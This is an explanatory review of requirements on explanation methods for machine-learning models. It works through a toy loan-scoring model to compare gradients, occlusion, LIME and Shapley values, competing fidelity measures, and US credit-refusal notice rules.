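# Requirements on methods for explaining AI models: fidelity, stability, computational cost and applicability

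## Explanation methods and the requirements placed on them

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the model's output. People need these methods because the models that predict best, including neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, use too many learned numbers for a person to work out the reasons for an output. A lender may have to tell an applicant why a model's output led to her rejection, and a radiologist may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Researchers call this field explainable AI, or XAI.

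Four requirements matter when choosing an explanation method. Fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. It has three kinds: run-to-run stability (the same model and input, with the method run again), input stability (a slightly different input) and retraining stability (the same input, with the model retrained on the same data from another random seed). Computational cost is the time and money it takes to compute an explanation, and applicability is the range of models the method can be used on.

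Most explanations that researchers compare take one of two forms. A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, while a rationale is a set of features identified as important, without numbers. Both explain a score, which is the model's output expressed as one number. Many methods also need a reference input, whose values represent absent features.

### A loan model

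A loan model with four inputs is enough to tell the main families of explanation methods apart. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick those reasons by computer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega invented the loan model to examine that proposal in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

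The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default that the model predicts, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The reference input is an applicant whom the lender approved. Compared with that reference, the refused applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation (she has drawn most of the credit open to her), a past delinquency and several recent credit inquiries. Let h, u, d and q stand for these four features, each equal to 1 at the applicant's value and 0 at the reference value. The score then exceeds the reference score by

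4·h·u + 3·d + 2.5·q

which comes to 9.5 for the applicant. Short history and high utilisation add 4 only when both are present; either one alone adds nothing. (A rise of 9.5 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of default about 13,000 times, so the figures suit arithmetic better than lending.) Delinquency and inquiries are easy to credit with 3 and 2.5. The trouble is the 4, which belongs to two features jointly, and the families of methods differ in what they do with it.

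### From gradients to surrogates

Gradient methods use the partial derivative of the score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score changes as that feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages this derivative along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the change in the feature. If h and u can take any value between 0 and 1, the plain gradient for h at the applicant is 4, because u is 1 there. Integrated gradients gives 2, because the derivative 4u rises evenly from 0 to 4 along the line. Both methods need a model with usable derivatives. A decision tree can produce the same scores at all sixteen combinations of the four features and still have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes fitting a smooth approximation to the tree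 and differentiating that instead.

Removal methods remove features and measure how the model's score changes. Occlusion resets one feature at a time to its reference value and records the drop in the score, which is 4 for history and 4 for utilisation. RISE, a method made for images, hides many random subsets of the features and gives each feature the average score over the runs in which it stayed visible. These methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model that one can query, because they need only its inputs and outputs.

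LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near one input. It generates altered copies of the input, queries the original model on each, gives more weight to copies close to the input, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Lee (2022), in lecture slides, writes the fit as a choice of a₀, a₁, … that minimises

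Σ_S π(S) · (a₀ + Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ − F(x_S))² + Ω(a)

where S is the set of features kept, F(x_S) is the original model's score with only those features, π(S) is the weight on closeness, and Ω is an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. With equal weights on all sixteen subsets of the loan features and no penalty, the fit gives history and utilisation 2 each. With weights that concentrate on near copies of the applicant, both coefficients move towards 4. The person running LIME sets those weights.

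### The Shapley value

SHAP and its relatives divide the score difference among the features with a rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to split a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Let N be the set of n features, and let v(S) be the rise in the score over the reference when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference values. The Shapley value of feature i is

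φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of the set S come before feature i. The second is what i contributes when it is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could be switched from the reference values to the applicant's.

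For short history, the second bracket is 4 when S contains utilisation and 0 otherwise. Four sets contain utilisation but not history. The set with utilisation alone has weight 1!·2!/4! = 1/12, each of the two sets with one more feature has weight 2!·1!/4! = 1/12, and the set of all three features other than history has weight 3!·0!/4! = 1/4. These weights add to 1/2, so the value for history is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The same calculation gives 2 for utilisation. Delinquency adds 3 in every order and inquiries add 2.5, so those are their values. The four values sum to 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5.

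That last property, additivity, means that the attributions sum to the score difference between the input and the reference. The Shapley value also gives equal values to interchangeable features and zero to a feature that never changes the score. If a model's score is the sum of two simpler scores, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two scores. No other rule has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, reached the same rule from different conditions. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (2018) summarises their result that, among explanations that are weighted sums of present-or-absent features, only the Shapley weights satisfy both "local accuracy", meaning that the sum reproduces the model's output, and a condition called consistency.

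On the loan model the methods so far return these numbers, taking RISE with every subset equally likely and LIME with equal weights:

| Method | Short history | High utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| RISE | 4.75 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 5 | 19.75 |
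| LIME | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Some of the agreement in the table is coincidence. LIME's fit also has a constant term of −1, so its linear model gives the applicant a score of 8.5, which misses the true score by 1. If the joint term were 4·h²·u, the model's score for each of the sixteen combinations would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values of 2 and 2. Integrated gradients, however, would give history 2.67 and utilisation 1.33.

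The disagreement affects the applicant. A notice with room for two reasons, chosen by Shapley value, would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting her utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors, and if the utilisation entry was a clerical error, she would have no reason from the notice to check it. Shanklin and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt the Shapley ranking, but they do not conclude that occlusion should replace it. When two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, resetting one leaves the penalty in place, so occlusion attributes it to neither. Robnik-Šikonja gives this weakness as the reason for moving from one feature at a time to all subsets, which requires evaluating 2ⁿ subsets for n features.

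The remaining families of methods would not add a row to the table. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are designed for images and have inner layers that hold grids of numbers called activation maps. It weights each map in a late layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and returns a heatmap of the image. The loan model has no convolutional layers, so Grad-CAM cannot run on it.

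A learned explainer is a second network trained once to produce explanations in a single pass. On the loan model, it would approximate whichever row it was trained to reproduce. FIMAP, a neural-network method by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, combines feature importance with counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the model's decision.

People can read linear models, short lists of rules and small decision trees directly, so these models need no separate explanation method. The rules that led to a tree's prediction explain it, though Robnik-Šikonja doubts that they help much when the tree is large. The loan formula is also a readable model, and it explicitly shows the interaction between history and utilisation, which a row of four numbers cannot do.

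### Where the requirements come from

Researchers have long justified their explanation methods by whatever properties those methods happened to have. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) collected the criteria that others had proposed or tacitly relied on, and sorted them into 36 items under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. They wanted every method to come with a fact sheet covering all 36.

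The functional items describe what an explanation algorithm can be applied to, and Sokol and Flach compare them to a checklist an engineer would use to choose an algorithm. F1 and F2 are the kind of learning and the kind of task, such as classification or regression. F3 is what the method explains (the data, the model or a prediction), and F4 is whether the explanation covers one prediction, a subgroup or the whole model. F5 is computational complexity. F6 is the range of models the method applies to, from a single type to any model. F7 is whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate method applied after training. F8 lists the feature types the method accepts, and F9 covers caveats, such as an assumption that features are independent.

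The operational items concern deployment and the people who use the explanations. They include the type of explanation (O1: an association, a contrast or a causal mechanism), its medium (O2), whether the user can interact with it (O3), and whether it uses the model's own features or a translation of them, such as image patches in place of pixels (O4). O5 is how much of the data and the model the user must be able to understand. O6 and O7 are the audience and the purpose, O8 is a warning to label non-causal explanations as such, O9 is any predictive accuracy lost by making the model explainable, and O10 is whether the explanation comes from the model, the data or both.

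This scheme places the four requirements in different categories. Computational cost (F5) and applicability to model classes (F6) are functional requirements. Fidelity falls under usability and is split into soundness (U1), how truthful the explanation is to the model, and completeness (U2), how well it carries over to similar cases. Many authors also use "completeness" for additivity, which is a different property. Stability falls under safety as "explanation invariance" (S3), which covers all three kinds of stability: similar explanations for similar inputs, comparable explanations across training runs, and identical explanations when the method runs twice on the same input.

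Putting fidelity under usability is awkward because the other items there, such as novelty, brevity and a preference for recent causes, depend on the reader. Fidelity is a relation between the explanation and the model, and readers are badly placed to judge it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, gives the example of a heatmap of a bird photograph. If the heatmap highlights the wrong part of the picture, the explanation may be faulty, or it may accurately report a faulty model, and nobody can tell which by looking. A heatmap that highlights the right part can also mislead, since a bad explanation can make a bad model look sensible.

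Sokol and Flach's sheet for LIME shows why the headings need to be read together. Under F6, LIME is model-agnostic, but its official code fits a linear regression, so a classifier must output probabilities and not just a class. Under F5, the sheet lists up to six steps for each explanation, including a query to the original model for every altered copy. Under S3, it records that the explanations may be unstable because those copies are random. Drawing more copies should make the explanations more stable, but it adds to the computation listed under F5, and Sokol and Flach found no guidance on how many copies are enough.

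### Other lists, and the same words for different things

In 2018, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec published an influential list of properties, which Christoph Molnar restates in *Properties of Explanations*, part of his online textbook. They separate properties of the method from those of each explanation it produces. The method's properties are expressive power (the form its explanations take), translucency (how far it relies on looking inside the model), portability (the range of models it works with) and algorithmic complexity. Each explanation has nine properties, including fidelity, stability, consistency and comprehensibility. This division suits the four requirements better than the five headings do, because one can largely judge applicability and cost from a description of the method, while fidelity and stability depend on the model and input.

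In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas that researchers use for properties of explanations and found that nearly all fell into four groups: robustness, fidelity, compactness (the mental effort an explanation demands) and homogeneity (whether a property such as fidelity is equal across subgroups of people). Computational cost and applicability are not among them, because a formula applied to a finished explanation cannot measure how long it took to produce or where else the method would work. The lists match up roughly as follows.

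| Requirement | Sokol and Flach | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | soundness, completeness | fidelity | fidelity | fidelity |
| Input stability | invariance ("consistent") | stability | robustness | continuity |
| Run-to-run stability | invariance ("stable") | stability | no group | consistency |
| Retraining stability | invariance ("consistent") | consistency | no group | left out |
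| Cost | computational complexity | algorithmic complexity | no group | efficiency |
| Applicability | applicable model class | portability | no group | efficiency |

The meaning of "consistency" differs between columns. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use it to compare explanations of different models that make similar predictions, not just those of one model trained twice. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for repeated runs on the same input. They deliberately exclude comparisons between models because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons, in which case their explanations should differ. Molnar makes the same objection.

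Efforts to harmonise the terminology have not made it consistent. Subhash and colleagues complained that what one author calls robustness another calls stability "or even fidelity", and four years later *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) still counts input stability as part of faithfulness. A claim that a method is "consistent" or "faithful" is therefore of little use without the formula behind it.

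### Why the four belong together

Someone choosing a method needs to consider all four requirements because each is easy to satisfy alone. A method that tells every refused applicant that the reason was delinquency is perfectly stable in all three senses, requires no computation, and works with any loan model. It has no fidelity, however, because its explanations don't depend on the model. Exact Shapley values follow their definition exactly, but with 40 features they require evaluating about a trillion feature combinations. A published score for one requirement alone cannot rule out either kind of failure.

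The requirements can also conflict, since designing a method to apply to many kinds of model may reduce its fidelity. Sokol and Flach point out that a model-agnostic method works from outside the finished model, so it cannot use anything particular to that model, and it adds a layer of its own that can make the explanation less faithful.

The importance of each requirement depends on what the explanation is for. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field needs firmer foundations, treats fidelity as typically necessary but rarely sufficient. It suggests prioritizing robustness for regulatory audits and computational efficiency for interactive debugging. Sokol's teaching slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, draw the same contrast with the example of a music service that explains its song recommendations. The engineer wants to know whether the method can produce explanations in real time,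 while the auditor asks whether the explanations agree with the model and "Will I get the same explanation tomorrow?"

Researchers have not studied the four requirements equally. Of the 41 groups of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish, 18 address fidelity directly and three more do so in part. Execution time is the only measure of efficiency, which they attribute to efficiency being simple to measure. They found no measures of portability, so they treat it as a property to describe rather than score. Fidelity has so many measures because there is no accepted way to measure it.

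## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers disagree far more about how to measure fidelity than about how to define it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), is much the same but uses the phrase "decision-making process". A neural network turns an input into a score through millions of multiplications and additions, and neither definition specifies which facts about that calculation an explanation has to get right. Much of the disagreement over measures comes from this gap, and some comes from confusing fidelity with other properties.

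### Properties that people confuse with fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model. It is separate from the model's accuracy, which is how well its predictions match the facts. If a lender's model refuses good borrowers because of a meaningless quirk in their postcodes, a faithful explanation includes the postcode as a reason. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing fidelity with answers that people have marked as correct. Those answers reflect what the model should have predicted, and its wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones.

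An explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to a human reader, without being faithful. For example, a developer could train a second network on explanations written by people, so that it produces a fluent reason for each of the first model's predictions. The reasons will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the first model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They hold that people cannot judge fidelity by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

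Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the right answers come with better-looking explanations, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they describe plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation and call pursuing it an ethical issue.

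In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both properties on seven collections of texts in which people had marked the supporting passages. They compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each word contributes to a later stage of the calculation. Attention agreed with the human marks better than LIME did on five of the seven collections. But on all seven, deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting attention's top words. On film reviews, for example, agreement with people was 0.42 for attention and 0.28 for LIME, where 1 is perfect. The average drop in the model's probability was 0.13 for attention and 0.19 for LIME. The deletion test favors LIME, which also works by altering the text and querying the model. Even so, the words that people found convincing were often not the ones that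 affected the model most.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared language models that explain their answers in words and found a positive correlation between plausibility and fidelity. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. A correlation across models is also compatible with plausibility and fidelity being distinct, since more capable models may write explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful, and any single plausible explanation may still be unfaithful.

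Additivity is easier to distinguish from fidelity. In the loan model, attributing 9.5 to credit inquiries and zero to everything else gives the right total, yet resetting the inquiries would lower the score by only 2.5. The occlusion values sum to 13.5, so they are not additive, but each equals the amount by which resetting its feature alone would lower the score.

Many authors also use "fidelity" for the agreement between a surrogate and the model it imitates. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) requires a local surrogate to capture the model's behaviour near the input. For numerical scores, a common measure is R², which is 1 minus the surrogate's mean squared error divided by the variance of the model's score. With equal weights on all sixteen combinations of the loan features, LIME's linear fit is off by exactly 1 on every combination. The variance of the score is 6.81, so R² is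 1 − 1/6.81, or about 0.85. Despite this fairly high R², the surrogate implies that correcting utilisation would lower the applicant's score by 2, when the score would actually fall by 4.

Khadka and colleagues illustrate a related failure with a classifier whose decision boundary lies far from the input. A straight line used as a surrogate can put every nearby point in the right class and still run at an angle to the boundary, so it misrepresents what would change the decision. Their method fits the surrogate to pairs of points on either side of the boundary.

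A surrogate can even match the predictions while using different features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that does not. Rudin does not claim to know what COMPAS computes, but argues that agreement between the outputs could not show whether it depends on race.

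### Three measures and the claims they test

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast of how the score responds when the input changes. Let x be the input, F the model's score, φᵢ the attribution of feature i, and I a change that the tester subtracts from x. The infidelity of the attribution is

INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Σᵢ φᵢ·Iᵢ − [F(x) − F(x − I)] )² ]

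where E_I is the average over whatever changes the tester has chosen. The sum is the forecast drop in the score, and the square bracket inside is the actual drop. Lower values are better, and zero means that every forecast was right.

The choice of changes can determine which method has the lower infidelity. If a tester resets one of the refused applicant's four features, chosen with equal probability, occlusion has an infidelity of zero. The Shapley values predict a drop of 2 for each of history and utilisation, where the real drop is 4, so their infidelity is (2² + 2² + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If the tester instead resets all four features together, the Shapley values predict the drop of 9.5 exactly, while occlusion predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of (13.5 − 9.5)² = 16.

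Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of these results. The gradient minimises infidelity for vanishingly small changes to single features, occlusion for resets of single features, and Shapley values for resets of random groups of features, with most of the weight on very small and very large groups. If the only change considered is the one from the input to the reference, an attribution minimises infidelity exactly when it is additive. An additive attribution is therefore faithful for that change but may be wrong for all others.

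For rationales, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures. Here F is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted, R is the rationale, x∖R is the input without the features in R, and x_R is the input with only those features:

comprehensiveness(R) = F(x) − F(x∖R)

sufficiency(R) = F(x) − F(x_R)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depended on the named features, so a large drop in the model's score when they are removed is good. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them. Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to produce the prediction by themselves. A low value is good, despite the metric's name, because it means that the score drops only slightly when the model sees just those features.

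To apply these formulas to an attribution, researchers take its highest-ranked features as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues set the number of words to the average that people had marked in that collection, so their test of fidelity depends partly on human judgement. They also averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, which is similar to the deletion curves that researchers use for images.

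The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The table compares three possible notices to the refused applicant, each with two reasons. It uses log-odds above the reference score instead of probabilities. This does not affect the rankings, because probability rises with log-odds.

| Reasons in the notice | Score with these two reset | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only these two | Sufficiency (low is good) |
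|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice naming history and delinquency is the best of the three by comprehensiveness. Resetting history alone removes the whole joint effect of history and high utilisation, which is 4, and resetting delinquency removes another 3. The same notice is the worst by sufficiency, because history adds nothing to the score without high utilisation. The notice naming delinquency and inquiries is the best by that measure.

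The joint effect causes the reversal. Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of heatmaps commonly assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. If the loan score were a plain sum of four terms, resetting two features would always remove exactly the score that those two produce alone, and the rankings would agree. Shanklin and colleagues construct another four-feature model in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. Their model is ordinary in that switching a feature on never lowers its score.

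### One requirement with details left open

Shanklin and colleagues explain such reversals by breaking a fidelity test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. One of the eight, faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, checks whether groups of features with larger total attributions produce larger drops in the model's output. Another, the prediction gap on unimportant features, perturbs the features that an explanation ranks low.

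| Criterion | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes of a chosen kind | the forecast change is close to the real one | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of a fixed size reset | summed attributions rise and fall with the score drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | the score drops | one comparison |
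| Sufficiency | only named features kept | the score stays high | one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to low-ranked features | the score barely moves in either direction | mean |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that people who disagree about fidelity share a general requirement that nobody can apply until someone fills in the details. Alternatively, people might hold rival concepts of fidelity, as they do of fairness, or they might agree on an exact quantity but measure it with different errors.

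Shanklin and colleagues make a strong case that measurement error does not explain why the two rankings differ. The notice that names history and delinquency has a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 6.5, and both figures are exact. More data or a better estimator would not make the rankings agree, because the formulas define different quantities. Measurement error can also occur, for instance when a tester estimates an average from too few random changes. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of reference input is part of the quantity's definition or its measurement.

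They also argue, independently of the eight criteria, that nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate until someone decides which claim a reader may take from it. The usual forms of explanation leave this open. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, or that they would have been enough for a refusal. A list of attributions could be a set of forecasts, a ranking, or a way of picking out the top few features.

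Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker. They point out that all eight criteria rely on the same evidence, the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones. But they only rewrote criteria that rely on this evidence, so their sample could not have included tests that look inside the model, and the absence of such tests is no evidence of agreement. They also exclude tests that retrain the model. They do limit their conclusion to the scope they set, and they give an example of what would count as a rival concept: the view that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it.

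*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* applies this view through activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. Suppose one version of the loan model calculates 4·h·u + 3·d + 2.5·q and another looks up the answer in a stored table of sixteen scores. They agree on every possible input, so any test that uses only scores must rate an explanation as equally faithful to both. An explanation of the internal computation should still differ between them, because the lookup table does no multiplication.

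Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption that hides this conflict, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They do not defend it, but many published tests rely on it, including those that judge an explanation by how well it mimics the model. Counting input stability as part of fidelity relies on another assumption they identified, that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

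The lookup table is a clear counterexample to the first assumption, so at least two concepts of fidelity are in use, one about behaviour and one about mechanism. Which one matters depends on the purpose. Whether the lender's computer multiplies or looks up scores makes no difference to the refused applicant, but it matters to an engineer who plans to edit the model, because changing one stored score has a different effect from changing the coefficient 4. If only mechanism counted, outsiders also could not test fidelity for any model they can query but not inspect. Shanklin and colleagues' reading fits the evidence well for the rest of the comparison between behavioural measures.

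### Reasons for refusing credit

If the general requirement leaves choices open, a developer could pick whichever test makes her explanations look most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues want developers to justify their choice based on the setting, and they try this approach on US notices of credit refusal.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs these notices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes its official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. The law here puts fidelity above plausibility, because the lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

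The law requires little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the rule, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, makes it insufficient to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's sample form is a checklist of reasons without numbers. The law therefore calls for a rationale. Infidelity needs numbers, so it can test the attribution behind a notice but not the notice itself.

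Recent changes in the law have left this duty in place. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew circulars stating that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but the regulation and its official interpretation did not change. The amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026 also leave the notice requirements unchanged. They removed the "effects test" for unintended discrimination, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

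Requiring lenders to state their reasons in adverse action notices makes them less likely to discriminate deliberately, but only if they cannot substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notices also tell applicants where they fell short. The legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives a short residence in the area and an over-extended financial situation as examples of problems that applicants benefit from knowing about.

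The Wells Fargo procedure groups related inputs into factors that a notice can name, computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this is the same as maximising a correlation. To compute the correlation, one resets random groups of factors, using the Shapley weighting, which favours very small and very large groups, and correlates the drop in the score with the share of the notice's factors that are in the group. The procedure therefore contains a fidelity test, so Shanklin and colleagues can ask whether the law supports the choices behind it. They examine the choice of altered inputs and leave the other two choices for later work.

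The law gives some guidance on the choice of reference input. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, so an approved applicant is a natural reference, and one who barely passed best shows where the refused applicant fell short. The official interpretation accepts a comparison with applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", but the same comment also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so a lender may use a borderline reference but does not have to. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for a borderline reference, but their worked example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

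The law gives much less guidance on joint effects. Dividing a joint effect equally between history and utilisation avoids counting it twice. That is a good reason to use Shapley values if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but Regulation B does not define the term that way. The aim of helping applicants correct errors and improve their records is a reason against dividing the effect, but it does not make occlusion the right rule either, because occlusion misses penalties that either of two factors can trigger alone.

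On the loan model, the choice of rule changes which factors appear in the notice. Shapley values select delinquency and inquiries, occlusion selects history and utilisation, and comprehensiveness selects delinquency with either history or utilisation. All three rules use the same model, applicant and reference, and each could reasonably be said to describe "the factors actually considered".

The CFPB's benchmarks do not settle the choice between Shapley values and occlusion. They compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which suits a traditional scorecard that adds up points for each factor. On such a scorecard, with a single reference, the two methods give identical results. A product such as 4·h·u has no separate score for history, so the benchmarks cannot be applied to it. The comment accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the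 benchmarks, but it gives no way to check similarity when factors lack separate scores, which is the one case where Shapley values and occlusion differ.

### Models that people can read directly

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using directly readable models instead of explaining opaque ones, because readable models provide explanations that are "faithful to what the model actually computes". She argues that a perfectly faithful separate explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which inputs those are. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

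She also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past offences predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Khadka and colleagues are less optimistic about readable models when the data have many dimensions or the relationships are strongly non-linear.

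Rudin's argument holds for a surrogate that stands in for the whole model, but not for every explanation. The statement "Correcting utilisation alone would lower this applicant's score by 4" is much simpler than the loan model and exactly true. It is incomplete, not wrong, and misleads only readers who mistake it for a full explanation, which is easy to do. For example, Rudin's heatmaps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used but almost nothing about why it chose a label.

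Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations which approximate a model lose information, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They therefore propose treating fidelity as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input space but not others. They leave a formal measure of "faithful enough" to later researchers.

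They also warn against treating a model's readability as proof that its explanations are faithful. Some researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until a series of studies cast doubt on them. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the weights can mislead because the network mixes information from different words before applying them, so a large weight at one position may reflect words elsewhere.

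The same caution applies to models in which one network selects passages and another predicts from those passages alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat these models as faithful by construction, assuming that the two networks are independent, and do not test their fidelity. The design guarantees that the predictor received only the selected words, but it does not explain why the selector chose them. If the two networks are trained together, the selector could classify a film review from its full text and signal the result through its selection, for example by choosing a comma for a bad film and a full stop for a good one. The selected text would then be exactly what the predictor used, but it would not show why the review was classified as positive or negative.

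Even when a model is fully readable, whoever explains it must still make choices. A lender who used the one-line loan formula would still have to give the refused applicant a short list of principal reasons and decide how to treat the joint effect.

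## How fidelity is tested

A lender that scores applicants with a one-line formula can check any claim about the formula by recalculating the score. Nobody can do this by hand for an image network with millions of weights, so researchers test explanations of such models indirectly. Most tests remove features from the input and record how the model's score changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

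A deletion curve plots the model's score as the tester removes features from the full input one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve counts as high fidelity. An insertion curve plots the score as the tester starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order. Here the score should rise quickly, so a large area counts as high fidelity. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both curves in 2018, in the paper that introduced RISE.

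Pixel flipping, which Samek and colleagues published in 2017, applies the deletion idea to patches of an image. As Shanklin and colleagues set it out, the tester replaces the k highest-ranked patches, each 9 by 9 pixels, with random values and averages the drop in the score over L steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ F(x) − F(x_k) ]

Here x_k is the image with its top k patches replaced, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A larger AOPC is better.

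The deletion and insertion curves can disagree, as they do for the loan model. Its Shapley values rank delinquency first and inquiries second, with history and utilisation tied for third. Another ranking puts history first, then delinquency, inquiries and utilisation. The table gives log-odds above the reference score, starting from 9.5 for deletion and from 0 for insertion.

| Ranking | Score after each deletion | Mean (low is good) | Score after each insertion | Mean (high is good) |
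|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley order | 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 2.63 | 3, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 5.88 |
| History first | 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0, 3, 5.5, 9.5 | 4.50 |

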